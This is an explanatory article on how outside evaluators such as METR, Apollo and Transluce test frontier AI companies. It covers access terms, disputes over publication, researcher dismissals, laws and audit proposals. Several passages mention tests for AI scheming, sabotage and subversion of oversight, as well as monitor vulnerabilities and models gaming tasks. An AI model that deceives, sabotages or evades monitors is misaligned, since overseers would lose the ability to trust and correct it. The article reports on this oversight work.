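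Government institutes can test for dangers that private organisations know less about. Anthropic works with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, it credits governments with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. The UK institute's work on jailbreaks and simulated attacks has produced some of the most useful results on both companies' recent models.

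Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage before OpenAI released it in July. Apollo's *Scheming research* describes the tests, which also compared the model with recent OpenAI models and earlier snapshots.

METR reviews companies' arguments as well as testing their models. For its review of Anthropic's February risk report, it read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR found the argument inadequate and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with changes they had discussed. A reviewer with only the published text could still have criticised the argument, but without being able to check the missing passages.

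For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk from misaligned agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In its three-week attack on some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, METR found several new vulnerabilities.

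Testers' findings also depend on which version of the model they receive. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers both early snapshots of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. Testers can use early snapshots to adapt their methods in time, but they need the final candidate to check whether the last weeks of training changed anything.

Testers often lack that time. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

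Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power. An evaluator that rejects a company's terms may lose access, and the company can choose another evaluator. Many evaluators still publish their full reports on their own websites. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" covers the evidence for a finding, the evaluator may be able to publish only the conclusion.

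Evaluators also have ties to the companies they assess. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free use of their models, which it acknowledges gives it a reason to keep relations cordial. It has also acknowledged that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the industry. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, so banning every such tie would leave very few qualified testers. It is more practical to disclose ties and set rules about who works on which project.

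Financial dependence is a more serious problem. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture, has a separate business promoting Anthropic's tools to companies. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, and it is hard to see how Accenture meets that standard.

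### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Reuters reported that in negotiations over the terms, both companies were still seeking strict control as late as 5 October over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

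On 15 October, Anthropic announced an arrangement that gives the outside evaluator METR employee-level access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* give most of the terms. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies how AI systems behave, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them.

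| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | A separate, agreed subject for each assessor |
| Team | Six METR staff | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: a six-week pilot |
| Access | Office space, company computers and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, snapshots, data and records; no internal Slack messages |
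| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff not approved in advance |
| Excluded | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

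METR may publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team works separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Anthropic withholds model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for its competitors, though it is willing to share details when the stakes justify it.

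These are METR's terms, and other evaluators get less favorable ones. Anthropic has three levels of access. SecureBio is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that Anthropic invited METR, while a bank cannot choose its examiner.

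Redactions can remove a lot, as they did from METR's November report on the pace of research. METR acknowledged, according to Infobae, that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the project behind that report was separate from the embedded evaluators, so the new terms may work better. But the same trade secrets are likely to come up again, because evaluators often need to know how a company trains its models to judge their risk.

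At OpenAI, each assessor has a narrower task. Apollo will assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight;
- strong tests and red teaming do not elicit subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. Its work is therefore closer to technical help than to an independent check.

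Under the publishing rules Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two days. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it. If it can't find the gap, and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company a great deal of influence over whether Apollo can report facts that leave no written record.

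Critics objected that these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that real employees can read Slack and talk to any colleague, as reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not truly independent if the company has the final say on much of its scope. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection is still reasonable.

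Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A follow-on study by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would come closest because it would include information on how test results inform release decisions.

Anthropic's arrangement is clearly stronger in principle, because METR can look for problems that nobody listed in advance, while OpenAI's assessors mostly investigate subjects agreed with the company. But OpenAI's approach is more precise. Apollo's four claims are specific enough that evidence could refute them, whereas a broad remit can easily lead to a less specific report.

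### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or done. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

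In an open letter, the three dismissed researchers wrote that they had coordinated their outside communication with board members and senior executives. They also denied being the source of a press article about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They feared that colleagues were now afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon its plans for outside assessors.

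OpenAI gave a very different account in a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what their letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

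Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence which account is right. A company can legitimately dismiss someone for mishandling secrets, but it can also use a confidentiality rule against a critic, and both may be true in this case.

OpenAI's assessors need candid conversations with staff, who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over information and outside safety organisations. Whoever is right in that dispute, an engineer who doesn't know which rule their colleagues broke will probably tell assessors less than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce this problem without discussing the three cases by publishing exactly what employees may tell an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

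### What the law requires

Laws now limit how much information developers can withhold, but let them choose most of the tests. The table shows the legal position as of December 2026.

| Law | Testing | Disclosure | Incident reports | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Required for general-purpose models with systemic risk, including adversarial testing | Reports to the EU's AI Office; the Code calls for public summaries in some cases | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Not in the Act; the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
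| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Under the developer's own framework | Published framework, and a report with each new model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, but developers must disclose outside evaluators' role |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Under the developer's own framework | Published framework | Within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Under the developer's own framework | Published framework | Yes | Every year, from 2028 |

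The state laws' main duties apply to large developers. New York's, for example, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A developer that does not sign the EU's Code must show in some other way that it complies with the EU AI Act.

A weakness of the state laws is that they hold each developer to its own framework, so precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. A regulator can easily establish whether a company ran a test it had promised, but will struggle to prove that safeguards were not "sufficient" if the company never defined the word.

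The EU goes further and requires evaluation directly. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to test models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026).

Illinois was the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An annual audit can check whether a company follows its procedures, but it can't serve as a check on each release because models come out too often. OpenAI released several between September and November 2026.

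The US government relies on promises from developers. In September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord doesn't set a minimum for how much access or time the evaluator gets. Kokotajlo told NPR that only a law requiring outside evaluation and specifying how extensive it must be would change the balance of power.

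### Grades and proposals for a proper audit

The AI Safety Index is an outside review of the companies' practices as a whole. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it had a broader set of tests and more varied outside testing.

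The reviewers found that company frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide. They also criticised leading companies for weakening their promises to pause. The institute told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before staff used a model widely. This advice, published in the month of the Hugging Face incident, now looks prescient.

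The grades are less precise than they look because they average the opinions of experts who each chose how much weight to give each indicator. Most of the evidence was public or came from a survey of the companies, which four of the nine did not return, so a company can get a low grade because it does little or because it discloses little. Either is a fair basis for criticism, but the grade doesn't establish how dangerous the company's models are.

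An auditor with access to internal records could check the claims that had to be taken on trust for the Index. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance, the first of which matches current best practice. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

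METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems to be moving towards the second level of this scale. OpenAI's pilots are harder to place because they give assessors private information but cover only parts of the company's work.

Brundage and colleagues also want to make auditors more independent of the companies they audit. They propose standard terms, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. They would create a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call urgently for ways of paying auditors that reduce their financial dependence on the companies.

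Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits. But the proposals would also impose stricter rules on those evaluators, so this potential gain is not a strong reason to dismiss the proposals.

Another useful proposal is that audit findings should expire. An auditor would state the conditions under which a conclusion holds, such as a particular model and set of safeguards, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions changed. Under this rule, an approval of GPT-6 Astra would not have covered the always-on agents that OpenAI built on it weeks later.

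Better access would not make the tests reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that results are very hard to extend beyond the settings where evaluators tested the model. Mallen still thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, warned that moving from one model to a whole system, and then to many agents, adds sources of variation that make results less accurate.

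Outside evaluators increasingly face the same technical limits as developers. METR had so much material from the Hugging Face incident that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The conflicting biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that a second evaluator can still catch errors the first one missed. This check is less reliable if both evaluators depend on similar AI models to read the evidence.
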